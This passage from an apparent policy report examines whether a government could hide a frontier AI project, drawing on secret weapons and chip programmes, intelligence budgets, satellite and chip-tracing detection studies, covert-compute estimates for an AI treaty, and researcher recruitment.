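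Thatcher and President George H. W. Bush used Pasechnik's information to press the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to let in foreign inspectors. In 1991 the inspectors visited four sites, where they found spotless production tanks and laboratories that staff had stripped of equipment. Their hosts denied everything or avoided their questions. The inspectors knew roughly what had gone on there but could not prove it. Kanatjan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. The same year, President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the programme had violated the convention, though officials under Vladimir Putin again described it as purely defensive.

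Some of the programme remains secret. Pasechnik and Alibek could describe Biopreparat, the civilian part, in detail because they had worked in it. The defence ministry ran a separate part, which outside specialists consider larger and more important. According to Zilinskas, as of 2016 all the official documents from the time were still classified, and the officers who had run the programme had spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

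Tens of thousands of people kept Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, secret for 15 years, but the Soviet state controlled the press, the courts and the borders, and few of its scientists could travel. A democracy could not easily copy those conditions. Even in the Soviet Union, most of the secret got out when one senior scientist managed to leave.

Zilinskas also describes leaks from an older Soviet programme that began in the 1920s. In 1938 the defence minister, Kliment Voroshilov, boasted in a speech that the country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and germ weapons against an aggressor that used them first. Other leaders were appalled, because they wanted the world to think that only capitalist countries had such weapons. After Germany invaded in 1941, its intelligence officers questioned captured soldiers who had worked at Soviet military sites before the war and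 identified several of the institutes involved, though some of what the officers recorded was wrong. Western agencies knew very little about the programme until American forces captured two of these officers in 1945.

### Hidden nuclear weapons programmes

Governments have also tried to build nuclear weapons in secret since 1945. Hiroshima had already shown that a bomb was possible. These governments most needed to keep their programmes' existence secret, because other countries might bomb the facilities or impose sanctions if they found out.

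Most countries have promised in treaties not to build nuclear weapons. They must declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the declared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect sites that countries had not declared. But in every known case, before the weapons programme produced a bomb, either other countries discovered it or its own government abandoned it.

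Iraq nearly built nuclear weapons despite regular inspections, and outsiders learned how close it was only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The failure shocked governments into strengthening the inspection system. Inspectors can now visit suspicious undeclared sites much more easily, often after a tip from a national intelligence agency. Baker knows of no major failure under the newer rules, which is encouraging, though a programme that evaded the inspectors would not appear in the record.

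South Africa kept capability secrecy for years after losing much of its existence secrecy. It secretly built six nuclear weapons while outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk told the world in 1993. Foreign governments had suspected a weapons programme since 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert, but they did not know how many weapons South Africa had.

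Foreign intelligence agencies have also believed in secret programmes that no longer existed. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons programmes that Iraq had already ended. Iraq had successfully hidden nuclear work before, so its later denials were hard to believe. A country with a history of secret AI projects might find it equally hard to convince a rival that it had stopped.

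### Chinese missile silos

In 2021, civilian researchers using commercial satellite images discovered that China was building about 320 new silos for nuclear missiles. China had kept a fairly small nuclear force for decades. The new silos outnumbered Russia's operational silos by more than two to one.

In *Eyes in the Sky*, Korda (2026) recounts how his colleague Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists used a short film of a military exercise, shown on Chinese state television, to find a missile training area of 1,000 square kilometres in the desert. Builders had covered the silos there with inflatable domes, like those that cover tennis courts in winter, to keep out the weather and stop satellites from seeing the work underneath. But the domes were distinctive from above, and once researchers knew to look for them, they found three more silo fields in northern China within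 a month.

The discovery of the silos was a serious loss of secrecy for a state with strict censorship and a great deal of empty land. The government itself had broadcast the film that led to them. The silos had to be large, fixed and numerous, so better staff discipline could not have hidden them for long. Commercial satellite images have also become sharper. Korda notes that in 2010 most commercial satellites could show an aircraft on a runway but not its type, while several companies can now take pictures sharp enough to show people.

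The images did not show how many silos held missiles, or how many warheads each missile carried. Korda says the fields can hold 320 silos' worth of missiles, which is an upper limit and gives little indication of the actual number. Satellite pictures of a large data centre would similarly show roughly how much it could hold, but not what was inside.

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, quickly confirmed the findings. It had probably been watching the sites already. If so, China had already failed to hide them from the country that mattered most to it, and the researchers only revealed them to everyone else.

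### China's chipmaking machine

The most useful recent comparison for an AI project may be China's secret effort to build extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print the circuits on the most advanced chips, including those that train AI models. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls have kept it from selling any to China.

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) revealed that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype machine early that year that could generate extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet produced a working chip. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor. Former ASML engineers had built it by taking apart and copying the company's technology. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

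China had announced that it wanted to make its own advanced chips, but it kept the Shenzhen project secret. Nobody outside the compound was supposed to know what the staff were building or even that they were there. One engineer, hired away from ASML with a large signing bonus, was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name. Inside, he recognised former colleagues who were also using false names, and managers told him to call them by those names.

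The electronics company Huawei coordinated a wider network of companies and state institutes involving thousands of engineers. It kept its teams apart, so they did not know what the others were doing. Staff on the chip teams often slept at work and could not go home during the week, and those with more sensitive tasks had limited access to their phones. About 100 recent graduates took apart lithography machines and tried to reassemble them while a camera filmed each desk. The project bought parts from old ASML machines on the secondhand market, sometimes through chains of companies that hid the real buyer.

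Despite these precautions, two people who knew about the project gave reporters most of the account, and others confirmed parts of it. Some supporting evidence was already public. The Chinese government had published its recruitment incentives, one state institute had advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers, and a team led by a former ASML scientist had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Auction websites listed old ASML equipment. Someone who had heard a rumour about the prototype could have used this evidence to check whether the rumour was plausible, though not to prove that the prototype existed.

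The secrecy did mislead outsiders for most of a year. In April 2025, when the prototype was already running, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He knew as much about these machines as anyone, but he apparently did not know how far China had got. He may still be right about a commercial machine. The technology's feasibility was never secret, because ASML's version had been producing commercial chips since 2019. A former ASML engineer told Reuters that this meant China was not starting from zero.

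Reporters continued to find clues in public documents. In a 2026 story about a less advanced type of lithography machine, Reuters used company and recruitment records to find that two Chinese toolmakers shared an address in Shanghai. It also reported that the EUV prototype was still years from production.

By the autumn of 2026, people in the Chinese chip industry were talking openly about EUV lithography. Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, told foreign journalists in September that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on the older type, as IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026) reported. A start-up called Langdao Silex unveiled a prototype light source, said that 90 percent of its components were Chinese, and promised to commercialise it within three to five years.

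*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubted that China could build a commercially useful machine in the next decade. They suggested several reasons for the publicity. One was to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls were pointless. Another was that state-backed research projects have to show results, and a prototype can bring in more money even when far from commercial use.

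If they are right, public funding gave Chinese projects a reason to advertise, much as private funding does for American AI companies. The evidence is only suggestive, since Langdao Silex is a start-up that may also want private investors, and nobody has shown that it belongs to the Shenzhen project. Still, a government that makes many laboratories compete for grants should expect some of them to boast. It could avoid this by funding a single project and judging its results in private, but it would have less competition and fewer ways to tell whether the project was succeeding.

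### How the cases compare

The table gives the time until the public learned of each programme. Rival governments may have known earlier.

| Programme | Workforce | Time hidden | What stayed secret | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCHQ's public-key cryptography | Three inventors and a small circle of colleagues | 27 years (1970–1997) | Existence until 1997. Feasibility and method only until 1976–77 | Academics reinvented it, then GCHQ announced its own role |
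| Biopreparat | 30,000–40,000 | 15 years (1974–1989) | Capability and method until 1989. Other countries already suspected that weapons work existed | Defectors |
| Hidden nuclear weapons programmes | Varied | Varied | Existence for a time, and in some cases capability for longer. Feasibility was public from 1945 | Discovery or abandonment. South Africa announced its own |
| Chinese missile silos | Unknown | Unknown (found in 2021) | The number of missiles inside. Existence lost | State television and satellite images |
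| China's EUV machine | Thousands in the wider network | About six years (2019–2025) | Much of the method and exact performance. Feasibility was already public | Insiders who spoke to Reuters |

The number of people involved does not predict how long these secrets lasted. Three people at GCHQ kept their lead for less time than tens of thousands at Biopreparat kept their secret, because outsiders could work out GCHQ's result independently. Nobody could have worked out Biopreparat's size that way, so it stayed secret until somebody talked. A new AI capability could stop being secret in either way, since another laboratory might build the same thing or someone who worked on it might tell a reporter.

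### Secrets that never came out

The table can include only programmes that became public. Any that are still secret are missing, so the table makes secrecy look harder than it is.

Studying only exposed programmes can make secrets seem much shorter-lived than they are. Suppose governments start 100 secret programmes in the same year, and each has a 5 percent chance of exposure every year after that. Twenty years later, about 64 have been exposed. A historian who studies those 64 will find that every one was eventually exposed, and that they stayed secret for about nine years on average. But with a 5 percent annual risk, the average across all programmes would be 20 years. The historian would underestimate it by more than half, even after describing every case correctly. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, because nobody can count the programmes that remain hidden.

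There is some evidence that such secrets exist. Outsiders know only the outline of the Soviet defence ministry's biological weapons work. The NSA has sometimes claimed that it developed public-key cryptography before academics did. In 1998, two decades after the first academic papers on this widely used technology, Schneier noted that outsiders still could not tell whether the claim was true.

Governments also choose which secrets to release. Ellis wrote that cryptographers usually get permission to reveal their work only once secrecy clearly has no further benefit. The secrets released this way are therefore mostly ones that no longer give their owners an advantage.

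For a government that mainly wants to hide its AI from rivals, the public record overstates some successes as well as omitting others. An intelligence service that discovers a rival's secret usually keeps quiet, so that the rival does not find out how it knew. A programme that the public has never heard of may therefore be well known to the foreign government it was meant to surprise. American officials may have known about the Chinese silos before Kristensen saw the film, and Soviet officials certainly knew about the Manhattan Project before American voters did.

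One partial remedy is to look at secrets that came out because a government lost a war or collapsed, since these events can expose a programme even if nobody leaked it. Iraq's nuclear programme, exposed after the country's defeat in 1991, had been far better hidden than foreign governments realised. The Soviet collapse was a less complete test because Russia kept many of the files closed. Two cases are too few to estimate how often programmes stay secret, but both revealed more than outsiders had expected.

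State programmes that are still secret probably tend to have few staff, no unusual buildings and no visible effects. GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography might have remained unknown if Cocks had not been due to give a talk. A more efficient way to train AI models could be a secret of this kind, at least until its owner needed a large data centre to use it.

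## Detection studies: budgets, chips, buildings and power

Even with a more efficient training method, a frontier project needs a great deal of money, chips, floor space and electricity, all of which outsiders can look for. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to estimate how small an AI project would have to be for outsiders to be likely to miss it.

### Paying for it

The United States publishes the totals of its intelligence budgets but almost nothing about what is in them. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies. The figure comes from *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), a notice that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must issue by law. A separate Military Intelligence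 Program supports operations by the armed forces. Manchester Times' *Military spy budget surges 49%, details secret* reports that the Pentagon's request for this program rose by nearly $16.4 billion in one year and that the Pentagon did not explain why. The increase brings the military request to about $50 billion and the total for both programs to about $132 billion.

Congress does not always grant the full request. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $33.6 billion for military intelligence (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*) and received $30.9 billion (Newsroom America, *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program*, 2026). For 2025, the latest year with a final figure, the national intelligence programme received $73.3 billion (ODNI, *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program*, 2025), almost exactly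 what the agencies had requested.

Secret military research has its own budget line. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) lists $37.2 billion for classified research programmes in 2026 and a request for $58.7 billion in 2027. This line may overlap with the intelligence totals, because the defence budget has long included money for intelligence agencies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* counts $52.3 billion in the Department of the Air Force's 2027 plan that goes to other agencies.

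Private companies spend far more on AI than the government spends on all of these secrets. By May 2026 capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. That is close to the $1.07 trillion for the whole American military in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

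The table shows how much of each American budget a state project would take if it spent as much on compute as OpenAI. The last column uses $122 billion a year, which is what the Manhattan Project's peak share of national income would come to today by the reckoning of Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*

| Budget, 2027 | Total | Share taken by a $50 billion project | Share taken by a $122 billion project |
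|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Program | $81.9 billion | 61% | 149% |
| Both intelligence programmes | About $132 billion | 38% | 92% |
| Classified military research | $58.7 billion | 85% | 208% |
| Whole defence bill | $1.07 trillion | 5% | 11% |

Even the cheaper project would either displace more than a third of American intelligence spending or push up totals that the government publishes.

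A published total is weak evidence of a secret AI project, though. The request for classified military research grew by $21.5 billion in a year, and the public does not know why. Epoch estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so the increase could pay for about 570 megawatts (MW), a bit over half the size of the largest site that Epoch knows of. Nothing suggests that the money is for a data centre, and a foreign analyst could explain the increase just as well with satellites, aircraft or missiles.

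A government that only wants to keep a classified AI project's capabilities secret doesn't need to hide the project's budget. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request openly includes money for AI, as well as for drones and the Golden Dome missile defence plan (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### Epoch's estimate of an "AI Manhattan Project"

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, asked how large a training run an all-out American project could manage by the end of 2027. They imagined the US government starting the project, pooling private companies' chips, and spending the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. The Apollo share, counting NASA's whole budget, would be $244 billion a year today.

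The estimated size of the training run was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and about 500 times that used for the largest model at the time.

One estimate of the project's computing power starts from its budget. If the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, puts four fifths of it into hardware, and gets 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, it can do about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days with its chips running at 40 percent of their top speed. A second estimate extends the trend in sales by Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, and assumes that most of the American share ends up in the project. This gives 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which needs roughly one kilowatt with its supporting equipment.

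Berg and Ho estimated that the whole cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power, more than New York City uses on average. They assumed all the chips would be in one place, because this is the hardest case for the electricity supply, and still thought the supply would be adequate. American companies already planned to add 8.8 GW of new gas-fired power in 2027, and the Defense Production Act would let the government put its orders first.

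The estimate also assumes ample money and political support, and it does not specify how secret the project would be. Berg and Ho pointed out that a war over Taiwan, one of the more likely reasons to start such a project, could cut off the supply of chips. Developers also need time for trial runs when they scale up this much, and more money would not necessarily shorten those runs.

Epoch AI had not revised the estimate by August 2026, but the power figure looks low compared with its newer data. Epoch reports that Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, uses 946 MW for about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 23 GW. Berg and Ho expected chips to become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, which would close some of the gap by the end of 2027, but probably not all of it.

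The date looks early. The largest AI data centre on Epoch's map in late November 2026 was an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. At 1,037 MW, it is about a seventh of the 7.4 GW that Berg and Ho envisaged. The size of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and would pass 7.4 GW in about the spring of 2029 if that continued. Companies are planning sites this large. Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimum Viable Project Architecture* describes a commercial project in rural Utah with some 60 buildings on 40,000 acres. It would use 9 GW, twice as much electricity as the whole state uses now.

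Private spending has also grown so fast that even $244 billion a year would be about a quarter of industry spending. To lead the field, a state project would probably have to take over private chips, as Berg and Ho assumed, and rivals already know where many of those chips are.

### Finding a data centre

Epoch AI has mapped a large part of the world's AI compute from public sources. By its own account, it knew of 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the total in late 2025, and 86 sites with 44 percent by September 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an estimate of 46 percent for 3 December, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent because nobody knows the world total exactly.

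The researchers usually begin with a lead from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for large areas of freshly cleared land. They found some long buildings and recognised them because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. Sometimes they find one site while looking for another, as when a search for one of Meta's data centres in Ohio turned up new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

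From above, an AI data centre looks much like a warehouse, but it has cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation beside it or on the roof, a combination warehouses don't usually have. Warehouses instead have loading bays and trucks along their edges, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains. Many satellite images are free, and commercial ones cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

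The cooling equipment also indicates how much computing is done inside, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch, called it "a very useful clue" to power consumption in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch's researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans to calculate how much heat the units can remove, then convert that into power for computing equipment. They estimate the number of chips from that power and what they know about which chips the owner has bought.

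At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch's researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling-water flow listed in a site permit implied almost exactly the same figure. Where Epoch could check its power estimates against other evidence, they have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. It has also made larger errors, once estimating an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because its researchers mistook one type of cooling equipment for another.

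Permit applications provide details that pictures can't show. American data centres normally need permission to run diesel generators because they pollute the air, and the applications often include the number of generators, the owner's name and blueprints. Applications are much less useful in countries that don't publish them.

Imagery can in turn expose false or outdated paperwork. The Federation of American Scientists compared pictures of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with their owners' announcements and found inconsistencies. Its report also describes an objection from the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. Epoch's later results suggest that this was too pessimistic about power, but Epoch still has to infer the number and type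 of chips from other evidence.

Epoch's map is missing roughly half of the world's compute, mostly because Epoch has not mapped it yet, not because it is hidden. Epoch started with the largest sites in the United States and has only recently looked much further. It also acknowledges that it could miss many sites below 100 MW, which together might hold a lot of compute.

### Tracing the chips

A government can also look for the chips. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and few buy them in large numbers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

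Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used Epoch's ownership data to examine how enforceable an international agreement on AI would be. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million were with a mix of smaller and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

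They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is generous because it assumes that one organisation has all of the missing chips, when many probably belong to ordinary firms too small for Epoch to have looked up. A million H100s in one place would also need about a gigawatt of power, as much as the largest sites on Epoch's map, so satellites would have a good chance of detecting a cluster that didn't show up in the sales records.

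But tracing a chip to its owner does not show where the chip is or what it is being used for. A state that directed one of the big cloud companies could use chips that analysts had already counted as Amazon's or Google's. A rival would then learn from the sales records only how much compute the state could call on.

### What outsiders can detect at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Detection again depends on cooling, because above 5 to 10 MW operators find it economical to install cooling towers or large water-cooled plants. A 10 MW data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building stands out.

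| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What outsiders can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large industrial site with obvious cooling and power equipment. Hard to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusual for the size of the building. Satellites usually find it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel. Satellite images alone are unreliable |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive from outside |

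These descriptions apply when nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that there is little research on deliberate concealment. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than the public research suggests, and they can combine satellite images with other evidence, including reports from whistleblowers.

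The 10 MW threshold rests largely on one experiment. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The result agrees with what engineers know about cooling equipment, which is a good reason to take it seriously. But four small sites are too few to show exactly where detection starts to fail, and Koopmanschap and Barten say a more thorough search might find smaller data centres.

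A classifier with a perfect score on the larger sites could still miss others. If it found 20 sites out of 20, for example, its true miss rate could be as high as 14 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Clymer could also test the classifier only on known data centres, which are probably easier to recognise than secret ones. False alarms are another problem when searching a whole country. If the classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads.

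Some AI data centres are hard to identify from their cooling equipment. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch reports that one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

Analysts could also search electricity records for data centres, if the local power company cooperates. A data centre draws about the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. A steady 10 MW load would therefore be a reason to look more closely at a building, but not proof that it contained AI chips.

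None of these doubts matters much for a project on the scale that Berg and Ho described. Their 7.4 GW is 740 times the 10 MW threshold, and a project one hundredth of that size would still be more than seven times the threshold. The full cluster would need about 250 cooling towers like those in Omaha, which handle about 30 MW each. Satellite images show builders clearing land and putting on roofs, so a foreign government with satellites would see the site long before it opened. A government probably could not hide the existence of a frontier-scale project in one place, at least from a rival that is looking.

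### How much compute a covert project could have

The most detailed estimate for a covert project comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about the future of AI. In July 2026 it proposed that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out the proposal, the United States and China agree to register nearly all of their AI chips and let each other inspect the data centres. Because either side might cheat, the forecasters estimated how much computing power China could hide.

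China could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, according to an estimate made with 80 percent confidence. American analysts might still be suspicious. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States is competent at looking for them.

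The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and investigators can trace most of the rest through chip companies' customer records. He estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of the chips.

The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range works out to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The lower figure is twice the size of the largest hidden site that Koopmanschap and Barten considered possible but difficult. The estimates don't conflict, because the range covers all the diverted chips in a country, while Koopmanschap and Barten's figure is for a single site.

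The forecasters nevertheless expect the covert project to advance very slowly. In one branch of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while its rivals use about half of the world's 200 million for AI research, or about 200 times as much compute. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

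That calculation depends heavily on how much the covert project can learn from others. A hidden laboratory can't easily get more chips, but it can read published research and copy better training methods. In the scenario, governments try to prevent this by restricting algorithmic improvements and letting progress come mainly from additional chips. Without such restrictions, a covert project would probably advance faster. The forecasters say that members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain very uncertain.

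The scenario also differs greatly from the present. No treaty obliges the United States or China to register chips or admit inspectors, so either could put far more than 1.4 percent of the world's compute into a classified project if it accepted that others would see the buildings.

### Known sites with unknown contents

The detection studies examine whether outsiders can find a site. A classified project can keep its models' capabilities secret even when its data centre is publicly acknowledged.

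Epoch AI's entry for a Google site, *Google Omaha*, gives an idea of what a rival could learn. It puts the site at 237 MW of computing equipment, 199,000 H100-equivalents and $9 billion, and lists four types of Google chip. But it marks the user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. Epoch's researchers often cannot tell which company uses a site, or how much of the site it uses, because the contracts are secret.

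A rival could also calculate a useful upper limit on the size of the site's training runs. At the 40 percent utilisation that Berg and Ho assumed, 199,000 H100-equivalents could do about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, around 65 times the compute used to train GPT-4. But the rival would not know whether the chips had been used to train one large model, run thousands of small experiments or answer questions from the public. It also would not know whether the training had worked. Better methods could get more out of the chips than the rival expected, as DeepSeek's did.

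Public funding might make the building slightly more revealing. A company uses much of its compute to serve customers, and Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A rival looking at a commercial site therefore has to guess how much of it is for research. If the site belongs to a state project that sells nothing, the rival can assume that almost all of the chips are for research or the state's own use, unless the project shares the building with a commercial service.

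The size of a project is only a rough guide to its likely capabilities. A foreign government that saw 7 GW of new computing under military guard would conclude that its rival thought the goal was worth a few hundred billion dollars. It still wouldn't know whether the rival had reached that goal, because governments have spent heavily on projects that failed.

### Cheaper models and a moving frontier

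Detection gets harder as AI gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

These prices are for using a model. The compute needed to train one matters more for detection, and it may fall more slowly, but better methods reduce it too. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of any agreement to fail. Inspectors can keep watching known chips, however few are needed to do something dangerous, but they cannot find a data centre that looks like any other small building. Alexander similarly argues that once an ordinary university could afford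 the hardware to train a dangerous model, no government could be sure that its rivals were complying with a treaty.

However, the leading laboratory would also keep improving. Suppose it has a 1 GW site and a covert project stays at 10 MW, with a hundredth of the compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 13-fold a year, the covert project can match the leader's present abilities after 1.8 years. If it falls only threefold a year, a figure invented for comparison, the wait is 4.2 years. If the leader's site also keeps growing at the recent pace, doubling every ten months, the covert project's delay grows each year by about four months at the 13-fold rate and about nine months at the threefold rate.

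A project small enough to escape detection by satellite would probably trail the leaders by years. A government trying to build superintelligence first would probably fail because of this delay. If it instead wants a model that can hack hospitals or power stations, an old frontier model may be enough, unless the targets have already used newer models to repair their software. The government would also gain little feasibility secrecy (hiding that a capability is possible), because an open project would usually have shown that the goal was possible before the covert one succeeded.

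The exception would be a covert project that found a much better method before anyone else, as GCHQ's cryptographers did. People disagree about how likely this is. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, in which case limits on giant data centres would achieve little. Another replied that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on scale, because many methods can be shown to work only in large experiments. If the second reader is right, a laboratory with 10 MW would rarely be the first to find such a method and would struggle to test one it did find. Neither reader offered much evidence, and the history of large laboratories does not settle the question, since few small ones have had the staff to look for such methods.

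## Recruiting and leaks: what the workforce gives away

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for papers on nuclear fission. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He concluded that all three countries must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to argue that the Soviet Union should build one too. A history quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books adds that the Soviets were also suspicious because no American had responded to the 1940 discovery.

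American physicists stopped publishing and did not hide it. During the war, TIME reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California was now secret and that American scientific journals had adopted voluntary censorship. The Physical Review had so little left to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

Linda Hall Library says Stalin promptly did what the letter asked, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether he ever saw it. On 28 September 1942, according to Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, the Soviet leadership ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research on fission and to report by April on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The Wilson Center says both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports about the British and American work prodded Stalin to act. Spies were already telling him much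 the same thing as Flyorov, so the missing papers gave him at most one more reason to believe the spies.

Flyorov also could not tell from the missing papers how much progress anyone had made. In 1945 he joined a Soviet mission to study the German bomb project, which had not got very far. In the journals, the German and American projects had looked the same. A project whose scientists stop publishing can therefore reveal its existence while keeping its capabilities secret.

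### Could leading AI researchers disappear?

Flyorov's method would reveal less today, because AI companies already publish little about how they build their models. Their researchers are easier to follow, since they speak at conferences and often announce new jobs online. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI, though the count could range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included. An intelligence service could track tens of thousands of people.

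People disagree about whether anyone would notice if a few hundred of the best AI researchers went missing. In an online discussion of the Manhattan Project, one participant pointed out that top physicists quit their jobs and gathered at a military site in the 1940s, though many people believe a secret AI project couldn't recruit top researchers this way without the world noticing. Others replied that the war explained the physicists' absence. Everyone expected scientists to help, and many had left their universities for secret work on radar or codebreaking, so a colleague who noticed that several physicists had gone had no reason to think they were all in the same place. Few people would have thought of a Manhattan Project either, because there had never been one before.

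Some participants doubted that this could work again. In 1943, knowing that the army was using physicists for something revealed very little, but someone who learned today that the army had hired many of the leading AI researchers could guess most of the secret.

However, AI researchers have ordinary reasons to go quiet. Some leave to start companies, and one of these, Safe Superintelligence, went two years without releasing a model. A government could set up a similar company as a cover, much as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat.

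Whether recruiting revealed the project would depend largely on how many people left their jobs and how quickly. Suppose that 20,000 people could contribute to a frontier project and that a tenth of them change jobs every year (both figures are invented). A government that recruited 300 of them over three years would add 100 moves a year to the usual 2,000, and outsiders might not see a pattern. If it recruited most of the 50 best-known researchers in one summer, others in the field would notice.

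### Clearances, nationality and pay

An American project would have to get security clearances for its staff. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that a first Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee now takes 243 days. Officials need 20 days to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. Intelligence agencies can take longer to vet their own recruits. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* gives an average of 9 to 12 months and warns that already having a clearance may not speed up the process.

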